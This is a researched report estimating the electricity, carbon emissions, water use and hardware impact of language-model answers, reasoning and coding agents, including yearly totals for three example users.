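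Shrinking a model that is already small may save almost no energy. When Caravaca and colleagues narrowed the layers of a Gemma model until it had 1.1 billion parameters, it used about as much energy as a version with 2.8 billion. A user who moves from a small model to a tiny one may therefore lose quality without saving much energy.

Estimates for commercial models are rougher still. Jegham and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, used more than 70 times as much energy on a long prompt as GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of its family. But OpenAI does not disclose its hardware, so they assumed eight chips for o3 and two for GPT-4.1 nano. That assumption alone makes the power attributed to o3 about three times as large as that attributed to GPT-4.1 nano. The rest of the gap comes from response time, which o3's reasoning lengthens.

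Even a 59-fold reduction in energy use saves very little energy in occasional chat. If the large model uses 0.3 Wh to write the boiler email and the small one uses 0.03 Wh, choosing the small one saves about 0.27 Wh, enough to run a ten-watt bulb for a minute and a half.

### Long reasoning and agents

Longer answers can raise energy use as much as using a larger model does. In tests on an A100 chip, Caravaca and colleagues compared longer exchanges with a baseline of a 100-token prompt and a 100-token answer. Raising the prompt to 900 tokens roughly doubled the energy used, while raising the answer to 900 tokens multiplied it by eleven.

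Reasoning models write much longer answers. Oviedo and colleagues simulated answers with a median of 5,000 tokens, about 17 times the length of their ordinary ones, and estimated a median of 3.9 Wh per answer, with the middle half between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. These estimates are probably too low for the longest answers, because the speed data they used stopped at 4,000 tokens and they assumed that servers generate tokens just as fast beyond that point. When Yang and Armour let four models write up to 128,000 tokens, the last stretch of output took two to five times as much energy per token as the first 8,000, largely because servers have to process long answers in smaller batches.

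Direct measurements also show a large gap between chat and reasoning. Across the models that Chung and colleagues tested on B200 chips, an ordinary conversational answer used an average of 184 joules (0.05 Wh) before overhead, while a hard problem with reasoning used 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh). Energy use varies widely between models. In ML.ENERGY tests that Oviedo and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 used 7.45 Wh per problem on the same kind of chip, writing over 11,000 tokens each time. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a long prompt to either DeepSeek-R1 or o3 uses more than 33 Wh, but they assume a small batch, which makes their figure hard to compare with the others.

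A small share of long queries can account for most of a company's energy use. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries a day would use 0.73 GWh (a gigawatt-hour is a million kilowatt-hours). If a tenth of the queries were long, the total would be about 1.7 GWh. The 900 million ordinary queries would use about 0.66 GWh of that, and the 100 million long ones would use more than 1 GWh, or about 10 Wh each. That average is well above the 3.9 Wh median, partly because a few extremely long answers raise it and partly because the total includes spare machines and networking.

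Garland and Heneghan find the same pattern across their six types of request. Average energy per request ranged from 0.26 Wh for chat to 5.5 Wh for what they call deep problem solving, with reasoning at 1.6 Wh. The most demanding tenth of requests used 58 percent of the electricity. That share depends on the mix of tasks they assumed, but the twentyfold difference between chat and deep problem solving does not. That difference is about as large as many of those between small and large models, and users control it partly through the reasoning setting.

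Agents use several times more energy because each task takes many calls. Outsiders can't measure a whole agent task on a commercial model, so they have to add up its calls. Using Garland and Heneghan's averages, a short task of ten code-writing calls would take about 5 Wh, and one of fifty calls with reasoning would take about 80 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues suggest instead counting all the tokens the agent writes and treating them as ordinary queries. By that method, the earlier 50-step task, with its 50,000 tokens, equals ten of their long answers, or 39 Wh. Epoch AI's method gave a roughly similar figure of 30 Wh for the same task.

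Neither calculation fully covers the text an agent reads. Garland and Heneghan allow for 3,000 to 50,000 extra tokens of documents and tool results in some agent calls, but the energy these tokens add depends on whether the server stores them between calls. Both studies also leave out the electricity used by programs the agent runs, such as tests and searches.

### Why published figures differ a hundredfold

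Estimates of the energy Llama 3.1 405B uses per prompt run from 0.2 to nearly 22 Wh for answers of the same length, and most of the difference comes from batching, or processing several prompts together. Caravaca and colleagues ran the model on sixteen A100 chips with prompts and answers of 300 tokens each. A single prompt took 21.7 Wh, while a batch of a hundred took 60.4 Wh, or 0.6 Wh each. Oviedo and colleagues cite a lower figure from the same study, 0.35 Wh, and estimate that storing the parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 would cut it to 0.21 Wh.

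The choice of what to count also affects the measured energy use, though less. Elsworth and colleagues recalculated Google's figure as many benchmarks do, counting only the AI chips and only the most efficient tenth of data centres, and got 0.10 Wh instead of 0.24 Wh.

Estimates also differ depending on whether they use the median or the mean. Suppose nine requests take 0.3 Wh each and a tenth takes 8 Wh. The median is 0.3 Wh, but the mean is almost 1.1 Wh. Garland and Heneghan get a median of 0.30 Wh and a mean of 0.80 Wh across all their requests. The median is the right figure for someone wondering about a single typical request, such as one email. Multiplying it by the number of requests underestimates the total, especially for a programmer who makes many long requests.

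The researcher Alex de Vries estimated in 2023 that a ChatGPT question used 3 Wh. That may have been reasonable at the time, since Google's reported improvement implies that its own median prompt used even more in May 2024. A short question to a large model now uses about 0.3 Wh, the same as the 2009 figure for a Google search, though a search today probably uses less.

Oviedo and colleagues argue that prominent public estimates overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. They compare each estimate with their own simulation of the same model. AI Energy Score, a public rating scheme, measured 1.72 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B, which they adjust to 1.01 Wh to account for 8-bit storage. Their simulation gives 0.09 Wh, about one-eleventh of the adjusted figure. After the same adjustment, the International Energy Agency's figures are about 21 times theirs for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and between three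 and four times theirs for DeepSeek-R1. They say the higher figure in each case leaves out batching and other standard ways of running models efficiently.

The simulated figures for ordinary chat are probably right. They come entirely from Microsoft employees, whose company has an interest in low figures, and who simulated the servers instead of metering them. But university researchers who metered the chips measured even lower energy use. The ML.ENERGY and Caravaca figures for Llama 3.1 405B are both 0.21 Wh on comparable terms, against 0.39 Wh in the simulation. Part of that gap exists because the simulation includes overhead and the measurements don't, but adding overhead to the measured figures still leaves them no higher than the simulated one.

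Some of the estimates said to overstate energy use are fair for the conditions they measured. AI Energy Score deliberately runs one request at a time so that it can compare models under the same conditions. Its 1.72 Wh is a fair measurement of a model serving one person, and someone who rents a large server for private use and sends it a single question may use that much. It is a mistake to apply that figure to a chatbot that serves millions.

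The correction also applies to short answers on busy servers, and long reasoning still uses a lot of energy. Oviedo and colleagues' median for a long answer is 3.9 Wh, higher than the old 3 Wh estimate. A programmer who heard only that AI energy figures were exaggerated could easily underestimate how much energy a day of agent use takes.

### Energy per correct answer

Energy per answer makes a model that is often wrong look efficient. A user who needs a correct result has to count the failed attempts too, which gives

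energy per correct answer = energy per attempt ÷ share of attempts that are correct.

Suppose a large model uses ten times as much energy per attempt as a small one and is right 90 percent of the time. The small model uses less energy per correct answer if it is right more than 9 percent of the time. A user could also try the small model first and use the large one only when the small one fails. If the small model succeeds half the time, this takes 60 percent as much energy as always using the large one.

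Both calculations assume that the user can recognise a wrong answer, and the first also assumes that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success. On hard problems, a weak model may fail every time. Yang and Armour measured energy use of 0.54 to 815 Wh per correct answer on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The highest values came from models that solved almost none of the problems, because the energy used in many failed attempts was divided among a few correct answers.

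Even among models that solved at least 80 percent of the problems, energy use ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, at medium reasoning effort, used the least, and GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, used the most. They ran on different hardware, which explains some of the 33-fold gap. These figures cover only the graphics chips.

Yang and Armour also compared models by their average score on seven tests of skills such as coding, mathematics and following instructions. Of the 82 setups, 61 used more energy than some alternative that scored at least as well, typically 2.6 to 4.8 times as much, depending on the hardware group. In the most extreme case, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning scored 77.6 and used 27 times as much energy as Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning, which scored 79.5. Both have close to 30 billion parameters in total, but Gemma uses only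 4 billion of them for each token and wrote no reasoning.

Choosing whether to use reasoning can save more energy than choosing the smallest model. Yang and Armour tested 44 setups with reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised energy use 3.7-fold on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100. Eight setups scored lower with reasoning on. In every hardware group, at least one model without reasoning scored within five points of the best while using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy.

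These results somewhat understate the benefit of reasoning, because the tests capped the length of answers. On average, the models hit the cap on 17 percent of requests with reasoning on and 3 percent with it off, and an unfinished answer usually counted as wrong. Raising the cap improved the scores of four models that Yang and Armour retested, but the energy needed for each extra point varied widely. For the last doubling of the cap, Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning needed about 1 Wh per extra point on the 2026 AIME problems, and GLM-5.3-Flash needed 239 Wh.

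A larger model can reach a given quality with less energy than a small model that uses reasoning. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) compares Llama models on multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. The 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 1-billion-parameter model prompted to reason step by step, and its relative energy use was much lower. Having the small model answer up to 16 times and taking the most common answer improved accuracy only modestly and sharply increased energy use.

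The case for small models is stronger on easy tasks. In the text classification study, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used a seventh of the energy of the 72-billion one, and its accuracy was 0.07 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone sorting holiday photos by caption may not notice that loss, but it should matter to a hospital sorting urgent messages. A simple statistical classifier was more accurate than every language model in the test, so the greenest choice for a task may not be a language model.

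In *Energy use of AI inference*, Mytton argues that energy per completed task is a more useful measure for agents than energy per query, because one user request can set off a chain of model calls, searches and retries. Tests on competition coding problems can't show which model uses the least energy per task on a real codebase, because those problems don't include reading old code or fixing earlier mistakes.

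The boiler email has no single correct answer, so the energy used depends on how many drafts the user needs. Each draft takes 0.03 Wh with the small model and 0.3 Wh with the large one. The small model therefore uses less energy if it needs fewer than ten times as many drafts.

### Ranges for comparing choices

The table gives rounded ranges for busy servers, including overhead. The ranges for short answers are the best supported, and the range for agents is a calculation. Energy use can exceed any of these ranges if the server is quiet, the input is very long or the model is inefficient.

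| Choice | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, short answer | 0.01–0.1 Wh | Llama 3.1 8B at 0.03 Wh, with a margin for other models and chips |
| Large model, short answer | 0.2–0.6 Wh | Google's 0.24 Wh and the middle half of Oviedo and colleagues' simulated queries |
| Large model, long reasoning | 2–20 Wh | Oviedo and colleagues' simulation, with a higher upper end for models such as DeepSeek-R1 |
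| Agent task, 10 to 50 calls to a large model | 5–80 Wh | Number of calls multiplied by Garland and Heneghan's averages |

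## From electricity to emissions, water and hardware

A large model uses about 0.3 Wh to produce a short answer, and a small one uses perhaps 0.03 Wh. The emissions depend on which power plants supply the data centre, so the same answer can cause nearly forty times as much CO2e in one American state as in another.

### One answer on four grids

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *eGRID Summary Tables 2023* (2025) give a national average carbon intensity of 771 pounds of CO2e per megawatt-hour, or 350 grams per kilowatt-hour. A large model's short answer uses 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, so at that average it causes 0.0003 × 350 = 0.105 grams of CO2e.

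The table repeats the calculation for three states. Vermont generates almost no electricity from fossil fuels, Washington gets 60 percent of its generation from hydropower, and West Virginia gets 86 percent from coal. The last column, for heavy use, uses the earlier estimate of 39 Wh for a 50-step coding task.

| Grid | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Small model, short answer | Large model, short answer | Large model, agent task |
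|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 24 | 0.0007 g | 0.007 g | 0.9 g |
| Washington | 121 | 0.004 g | 0.036 g | 5 g |
| US average | 350 | 0.011 g | 0.105 g | 14 g |
| West Virginia | 893 | 0.027 g | 0.27 g | 35 g |

Location affects emissions more than model size does when the grids' carbon intensities differ by a larger factor than the models' energy use. West Virginia's carbon intensity is 38 times Vermont's, while the large model uses ten times the energy of the small one, so the large model in Vermont emits about a quarter as much as the small model in West Virginia. West Virginia's carbon intensity is slightly less than ten times Washington's, so the large model in Washington emits a little more than the small one in West Virginia.

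Vermont also generates too little electricity to matter much, about 2.5 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, used 44 terawatt-hours of energy in 2025, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. Emissions per kilowatt-hour differ less between larger grids. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the 2025 average at 170 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour in the European Union, 435 worldwide and 530 in China. Generating an answer on the EU's average grid instead of China's cuts its emissions by a factor of three, which is less than the smaller model saves. Users can't choose the grid anyway, because the company decides where each request goes.

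### What clean-energy contracts change

Companies report the emissions from their electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grids where the data centres are. The market-based method also credits the company for the clean electricity it has contracted to buy, even if that electricity reaches the grid somewhere else.

Google's figure of 0.03 grams of CO2e for the median Gemini prompt is market-based. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the prompt's 0.24 Wh by Google's market-based rate for 2024, 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, to get 0.023 grams. They then added 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware. Google's location-based rate for the same year, 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, would give 0.083 grams for the electricity and about 0.09 for the whole prompt, nearly three times the published figure.

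The gap has since grown. According to Ernst & Young's review, Alphabet's electricity emissions for 2025 were 15.1 million tonnes by location, more than five times the 2.8 million by market. Dividing both by Alphabet's total energy use, which includes a little fuel, gives roughly 344 and 64 grams per kilowatt-hour. So the grids Google uses emitted about as much per kilowatt-hour as the year before, while the market-based figure for an identical prompt fell by about a third.

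Alphabet's clean-energy contracts reduce its reported emissions far more in North America than in Asia-Pacific. In North America, its market-based emissions were 0.8 million tonnes, compared with 11.7 million by location. In Asia-Pacific they were 1.9 million, compared with 2.2 million, because places such as Singapore and Taiwan have little land for wind and solar farms. Google's data centres in the region ran on only 13 percent carbon-free electricity, according to S&P Global (2026).

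Whether the market-based figure is fair depends on whether the contracts lead to clean power plants that wouldn't otherwise exist. Some probably do. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* counts over 12 gigawatts of clean energy contracts signed in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. But Carbone 4, a French climate consultancy, argues in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* that the accounting rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation. A critic quoted in Computer Weekly says that clean energy bought elsewhere obscures Google's real emissions.

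Timing is a further weakness. Alphabet reports that it bought enough renewable electricity to match 100 percent of its use over the year, but annual matching lets solar power bought at noon offset gas power used at midnight. In 2025 Google began using certificates that match purchases to use hour by hour. A proposed change to the international accounting rules would also match them hourly, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*.

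The location-based figure is safer for comparing two models. The market-based figure is right only if the company adds a unit of clean power for every extra unit of electricity it uses. The choice of method rarely changes which model has lower emissions, because a company's clean-power contracts usually cover both its small and large models.

### Which power plant runs harder

Both methods use averages, which include dams and reactors that would have produced the same amount whatever the user did. Grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment. Wind, solar and nuclear plants cost little to run and usually produce all they can, so when demand rises, mostly gas and coal plants burn more fuel. The emissions from the next unit of demand, called marginal emissions, are the better guide to a choice between models because they are the emissions that the choice would change.

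Nobody can trace one answer to one power plant, but the EPA publishes a rough substitute, the non-baseload rate, which gives more weight to plants whose output follows demand. *Electricity supplied from grid (non-baseload)* (2026), from the data company Climatiq, recommends this type of rate for estimating the emissions avoided by using less electricity. The US rate for 2023 is 626 grams per kilowatt-hour, 1.8 times the average rate. At that rate, a large model's short answer causes about 0.19 grams of emissions instead of 0.105, and the 39 Wh agent task 24 grams instead of 14.

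Marginal rates also make location less important. In the Northwest, the average rate is 288 grams per kilowatt-hour but the non-baseload rate is 736, because dams supply much of the ordinary load and fossil plants supply much of the added demand. Across EPA's 27 grid regions, the dirtiest has 6.4 times the carbon intensity of the cleanest on average rates, but only 2.1 times on non-baseload rates. Using a model that needs a tenth of the energy therefore saves more than moving the request between any two of these regions.

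The non-baseload rate is a yearly figure and can be badly wrong for a given hour. On a windy night when the grid has more clean power than it can use, extra demand may cause almost no emissions. If a coal plant supplies the extra electricity, it emits about 1,050 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 435 for an average gas plant, according to EIA's *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour of U.S. electricity generation?*.

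Over several years, lasting growth in demand leads companies to build new power plants. Worldwide, the new supply is mostly clean. Solar power met three-quarters of the net rise in electricity demand in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026).

The United States did worse that year. The US Energy Information Administration's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026) reports that the power sector generated 119 terawatt-hours more than in 2024. Solar generation rose by 75 terawatt-hours and wind by 12, but coal rose by 85 while gas fell by 64. Emissions rose by 58 million tonnes, or about 490 grams for each additional kilowatt-hour. This is not a marginal rate for AI, because data centres were only one cause of the growth in generation, along with a hot summer and new factories, and the shift from gas to coal would have raised emissions even if demand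 had stayed flat.

### Data centres with their own gas plants

Grid connections can take years, so many developers now plan to generate electricity on site. According to E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*, the data-centre tracking firm Cleanview found that 30 percent of planned data-centre capacity is due to use power that developers generate themselves, mostly from gas. Some of this power comes from generators on truck trailers.

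In March 2026, data centres worldwide were running only 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power, but about 114 gigawatts were planned, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By August, Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, had counted 99 proposed American plants with a combined capacity of 126 gigawatts. If all of these ran at the industry's usual 60 percent of capacity, they would emit 318 million tonnes of CO2 a year, about a fifth of what the US power industry emits now.

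Much of this will never get built. Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double in six months*, counts more broadly and finds 189 gigawatts in development to power data centres directly, of which only 16.9 are under construction. More than half of the projects have not named a maker for their turbines or engines, and the leading turbine makers have waiting lists of several years. The shortage also makes the plants dirtier, because nearly half of the proposed data-centre capacity uses engines or simple turbines, which burn more gas per kilowatt-hour than the combined-cycle plants that utilities prefer.

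Day and Chediak's totals work out to about 480 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. At a site that runs entirely on such a gas plant, average and marginal emissions are nearly the same, because every extra unit of electricity comes from burning more gas. A short answer there would cause about 0.14 grams of CO2 with a large model and about 0.014 with a small one. The plant's emission rate is higher than the US average but lower than the non-baseload rate, which includes a lot of coal. Switching to on-site gas would change emissions most in places with clean grids. A data centre in Washington that burns its own gas gets no power from the state's dams, and its owner's solar contracts in another state don't reduce the gas it burns.

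Most answers in late 2026 still come from data centres on the grid, so the non-baseload rate remains a reasonable guide for American users. Choosing the small model for the boiler email saves 0.27 Wh, which avoids about 0.17 grams of emissions at that rate, or 0.13 grams at a gas-powered site.

### Should an answer carry a share of the training?

Apart from the small addition for Google's hardware, the figures so far cover only the electricity used to generate an answer. A life-cycle assessment also counts training, chip manufacture and buildings. The best-known one for a commercial language model is *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), which the French developer Mistral AI produced with Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency. It covers Mistral Large 2, uses location-based electricity figures and includes the manufacture of servers.

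Mistral AI puts the model's total emissions at 20,400 tonnes of CO2e as of January 2025, and those of a 400-token answer from its chatbot at 1.14 grams. It calls the total the footprint of training but adds "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear what the total covers. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* interprets it as training plus 18 months of operation. That is probably right, because the published breakdown, as reported in TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?*, attributes 85.5 percent of the emissions to training and use together. The 20,400 tonnes is therefore best treated as an upper limit for training.

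Each answer's share of the training footprint depends almost entirely on how many answers the model will ever produce, as the calculation below shows using Mistral AI's total.

| Answers over the model's lifetime | Share per answer | Compared with the answer's own 1.14 g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.4 g | 18 times as much |
| 18 billion | 1.13 g | About the same |
| 100 billion | 0.2 g | About a fifth |

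Training's share of a model's lifetime computing is probably at the low end for very popular models. If it is a tenth, as in the estimate Kim and colleagues cite, spreading training across all the model's answers adds about a ninth to the computing for each one.

A user deciding which model to use should not count this share, because the training is already done. One more answer slightly lowers every other user's share but leaves total training emissions unchanged. Counting the share could also make a large model that has given a hundred billion answers look cleaner than a small one that few people use, even though switching to the small one would cut emissions.

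It is also hard to say how much training should be attributed to a small model. Google uses larger Gemini models to train some of its smaller ones, as Elsworth and colleagues explain. Part of the large model's training was therefore needed for the small one too, and there is no obvious rule for dividing it between them.

A government assessing a model's total effect on the climate, or a buyer comparing companies' whole products, does need a total that includes training, and Mistral AI reasonably wants developers to publish it. A better argument for attributing training impacts to users is that their demand funds the next model. If so, they should count the extra training their use causes, which could be more or less than a share of the past training, depending on whether demand for large models leads companies to build more.

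### Making the chips

A chip can do only so much work before its owner replaces it, and each answer uses some of that capacity. Answering a question doesn't use up a trained model in this way, although both the chip and the model were made beforehand. A large model that occupies more chips for longer leaves less room for other requests, and if many people use it, the operator has to buy more chips. It therefore makes sense to assign each answer a share of the environmental impact of making chips, based on the chip time it uses, which is usually less for a small model.

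Google attributes about 0.010 grams of the prompt's footprint to hardware, including a small amount for the company's direct emissions. That is 30 percent of the footprint by the market-based method but about 11 percent by the location-based method, mostly because the market-based method credits Google for clean energy, which shrinks the electricity part. Mistral AI's breakdown leaves 14.5 percent for everything other than training and use, which is reasonably close to the lower figure. Both companies' figures are rough, and Mistral AI notes that nobody has yet produced a reliable life-cycle inventory for GPUs. Carbone 4 asks Nvidia and its suppliers to release more data.

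Hardware looks much more important in company totals than in per-prompt figures. Alphabet's emissions from capital goods, mainly servers and buildings, were about 9 million tonnes in 2025, more than three times its market-based electricity emissions. According to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), making AI hardware caused most of an 18 percent rise in Google's total emissions that year. Companies report these emissions in the year they buy the equipment, while a per-prompt figure spreads them over the equipment's working life, so a building boom raises the company total first.

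Carbon figures also leave out damage from mining and electronic waste. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists resource depletion and toxicity among the material harms of AI. Mistral AI reports that each answer depletes scarce minerals by the equivalent of 0.16 milligrams of antimony, but this figure doesn't measure the effects on people who live near the mines.

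### Water

Data centres use water mainly for cooling. Many evaporate it to carry away heat, because this uses less electricity than cooling with air alone. Google's sites consume 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, which comes to 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops, for the median prompt. At the same rate, the 39 Wh agent task would use around 45 millilitres, or three tablespoons.

Mistral AI reports 45 millilitres of water for a single chatbot answer, over 170 times Google's figure for a prompt. Google counts only water evaporated at its own sites, while Mistral AI also includes upstream uses such as server manufacture and electricity generation. Coal, gas and nuclear plants that make steam often evaporate water to cool the steam, while wind turbines and solar panels need almost none. Some of the gap must also come from differences between the models and how efficiently they run,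 but neither company has published enough to say how much.

Even a complete count of litres would be a poor measure of harm, because the effect of using a litre of water depends on where and when it is taken, whereas a gram of CO2 warms the climate equally wherever it is released. A litre matters far more in a dry valley in August than beside a large river in a wet country, so a company can't fully make up for its water use by saving water elsewhere. Google says it replenished about 78 percent of the fresh water it consumed in 2025, through projects in 97 river basins and other watersheds, but this helps a town with a falling water table only if enough of the water returns to that town's supply.

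The most important choices for water are therefore where to build data centres and how to cool them. Google plans to use air cooling during normal operation at new data centres where water is scarce. It also designed its site at Horndal in Sweden for air cooling after residents worried about a nearby lake, as PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* reports. Air cooling usually takes more electricity, so saving water at a site can raise its emissions. A smaller model avoids that trade-off because it produces less heat. The few drops it saves per email would hardly matter even in a drought, but millions of agent tasks a day at one site in a dry region could strain the local supply.

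## What a year of use adds up to

Three users show how much a year's total depends on the kind of use. User A asks a chatbot 20 ordinary questions a day. User B asks the same number but has the model reason at length about each. User C is a programmer who runs coding agents all day. Their emissions below are calculated at the US average of about 350 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. At the non-baseload rate for extra demand, they would be 1.8 times as high.

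### Twenty questions a day

User A asks 7,300 questions a year. A large model uses 2.2 kWh to answer them, at 0.3 Wh each, and a small model uses 0.2 kWh, at 0.03 Wh each. Moving to the small model saves about 2 kWh and 0.7 kg of CO2e a year. Given the range of measured values, the saving could be from 0.7 to 4.3 kWh.

Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* says 2.4 kWh is enough to run a tumble dryer for one cycle or drive an electric car eight miles. At the central estimate, user A saves less electricity in a whole year than one dryer cycle uses.

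User B's answers take far more electricity. Oviedo and colleagues estimated a median of 3.9 Wh for a long answer. At that rate, user B's 7,300 answers use 28 kWh, about as much as a dozen dryer loads, and cause 10 kg of emissions. The same researchers' calculation for a whole service implies an average of 10 Wh per answer, which would bring user B's year to 73 kWh and 26 kg.

User B could save about 26 of the 28 kWh either by switching to a small model that reasons at the same length or by keeping the large model and turning off the long reasoning. Turning off the reasoning is more reliable, because some small models write far more reasoning tokens than large ones. User B loses nothing by doing so if the questions are as simple as user A's, but answers to hard questions may get worse.

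### A programmer's $5,871 of tokens

User C can be based on a real case. In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, the software developer Hadley Wickham (2026) added up his use of coding agents over about 6.3 months, from May to November. The tokens cost $5,871, including $2,510 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and $645 for Kimi K3. The agents processed about 6 billion tokens but generated only 34 million of them. The rest were input, mostly the same instructions and code sent again in call after call.

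Wickham first estimated the electricity used to run Kimi K3, whose size is public. A server with eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 12.7 kilowatts at full load, and cooling and other overhead bring that to 15.9. At 75 percent load, the server would process 93 billion tokens a month. Wickham calculated that this would take 12,600 kWh, or about 0.14 kWh per million tokens.

The other models' sizes are secret, so Wickham assumed that energy use is proportional to price. Kimi K3 cost $0.69 per million tokens and used about 0.2 kWh per dollar. At that rate, the total spending corresponds to 1,200 kWh, which scales to 2,200 kWh and 780 kg of CO2 over a full year.

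Wickham's house uses about 21,500 kWh a year, so the agents add roughly a tenth to that. Wickham's 45 flights in twelve months emitted an estimated 25,400 kg, and the agents add only 3 percent to that. Few people fly that much, so the 3 percent is a poor guide for anyone else. The average British footprint from energy and industry is around 7 tonnes, according to Sustainability by Numbers, and the agents' 780 kg is 11 percent of that.

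The estimate of 0.14 kWh per million tokens is about a third too high. Wickham correctly adds 10 percent to the energy per token because the server runs at only 75 percent load, but applies that 10 percent to the server's full power. This gives 17.5 kilowatts, more than the server draws at full load. Wickham then divides by the smaller number of tokens, which counts the partial load twice. The corrected rate is about 0.10 kWh per million tokens, which lowers the yearly total from 780 kg to about 590 kg.

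A bigger uncertainty is the energy used to process the text that the agents read. Servers had stored 98 percent of that text from earlier calls, and reusing a stored token takes much less energy than writing a new one. Wickham applies the same energy rate to every token. That works on average if the speed test behind the rate had a similar mix of stored, newly read and written tokens, but Wickham doesn't report the test's mix.

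If stored text took no energy, the total would be far lower. At the earlier estimate of 39 Wh per 50,000 written tokens, the 34 million written tokens used about 27 kWh. The 113 million input tokens that did not come from storage add about 25 kWh by Epoch AI's method. At that rate, a year's use would come to roughly 100 kWh and 35 kg. This estimate is too low, because the chip has to fetch the stored results again as it writes, but it shows how much of the 780 kg depends on using a single rate for all tokens.

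Ritchie also estimates heavy agent use by counting tasks. A person who gives an agent four tasks an hour for six hours, at 100 Wh each, uses 2.4 kWh a day. Over 250 working days, that would come to 600 kWh and 210 kg of emissions. The 100 Wh is double the chip energy that the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) estimates for an agent making four to six calls with reasoning. The IEA's estimate is probably too high per call, because it uses benchmark results that don't represent an efficient commercial service, but many real tasks take more than six calls.

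A few hundred kilograms a year therefore seems a reasonable estimate for user C. The evidence doesn't support anything more exact.

### Does energy follow price?

Wickham defends the price assumption by arguing that electricity is the main extra cost of serving a token. But electricity is a very small part of what the price has to cover. In an earlier post, *How much do tokens really cost?* (2026), Wickham put the cost of running a Kimi K3 server at about $23,000 a month. About $17,000 of that pays for the $550,000 machine, and only about $700 for power.

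The assumption could still hold. A model that occupies the server for twice as long uses about twice the electricity and accounts for twice as much of the machine's cost, so energy and cost rise together. Profit margins are a more serious problem, because prices may be far above cost. Wickham estimates that Kimi K3 costs $0.25 per million tokens to run, while several providers charge the equivalent of $1.13.

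Even the price of a single model varies too much to be a good measure of energy. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, 21 providers sold Kimi K3 in November 2026 at prices from $0.59 to $1.81 per million tokens for typical agent work. If emissions were estimated from price, a customer who switched from the cheapest provider to the most expensive would appear to triple their emissions while running the same model.

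Prices also change for reasons unrelated to electricity. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent on 31 July, according to 华尔街见闻's *开源崛起、降价80%，大模型真的还能赚到钱吗？*, a Chinese analysis of AI companies' profits. The model's energy use is unlikely to have fallen by 80 percent on the same day. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes Chinese developers that cut prices by up to 99 percent within six months and introduced separate peak and off-peak rates. An off-peak discount can mislead users about energy use, because a half-empty server uses more energy per token.

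The large American models probably carry higher margins than Kimi K3, because few providers compete to sell the same model. Higher margins mean less electricity used per dollar spent. The table shows how user C's yearly emissions change if the other models use more or less energy per dollar than Kimi K3. The $645 spent on Kimi K3 is counted as before.

| Energy per dollar, other models compared with Kimi K3 | With Wickham's 0.14 kWh per million tokens | With the corrected 0.10 kWh |
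|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1,480 kg | 1,110 kg |
| The same | 780 kg | 590 kg |
| Half | 430 kg | 330 kg |
| A fifth | 225 kg | 170 kg |

The top row could apply if a company sold its large models at unusually thin margins. Wickham finds little sign of this in prices per token but thinks subscriptions are subsidised, citing an estimate that a $200 monthly plan buys between $2,000 and $10,000 worth of tokens. By that estimate, subscribers who multiplied their $200 by Wickham's rate would underestimate their emissions by a factor of 10 to 50.

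Another check doesn't use prices. If all 6 billion tokens had used energy at Kimi K3's corrected rate, the year would come to about 1,160 kWh and 400 kg. This estimate leaves out differences between models and still counts stored text at the same rate as other text.

### A tiny share of everyone's emissions

The writer Andy Masley argues in *For the climate, little things don't add up* that small savings, such as the 0.7 kg a year from user A's choice, add up in absolute terms when everyone makes them, but not as a share of emissions. If an activity causes 1 percent of one person's emissions, and everyone behaves like that person, it causes 1 percent of everyone's emissions. Masley's example is stopping the microwave a second early. If the whole world did this, it would save more energy than one person uses in a lifetime, but it would still be a useless climate policy.

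Masley estimates that all AI caused about 30 million of the world's 41,600 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2024, or 0.07 percent. The essay also says that 100 chatbot prompts add about 0.007 percent to a person's emissions for the day, but this appears to be a slip. In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, Masley puts one prompt at less than 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions, which makes 100 prompts nearly 0.07 percent, still a tiny share.

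Ritchie reached a similar conclusion in 2025, calculating that ten questions a day would add 11 kg a year to a person's footprint, or 0.16 percent for the average Briton. That calculation used the old estimate of 3 Wh per question, so the true figures are probably about a tenth as high.

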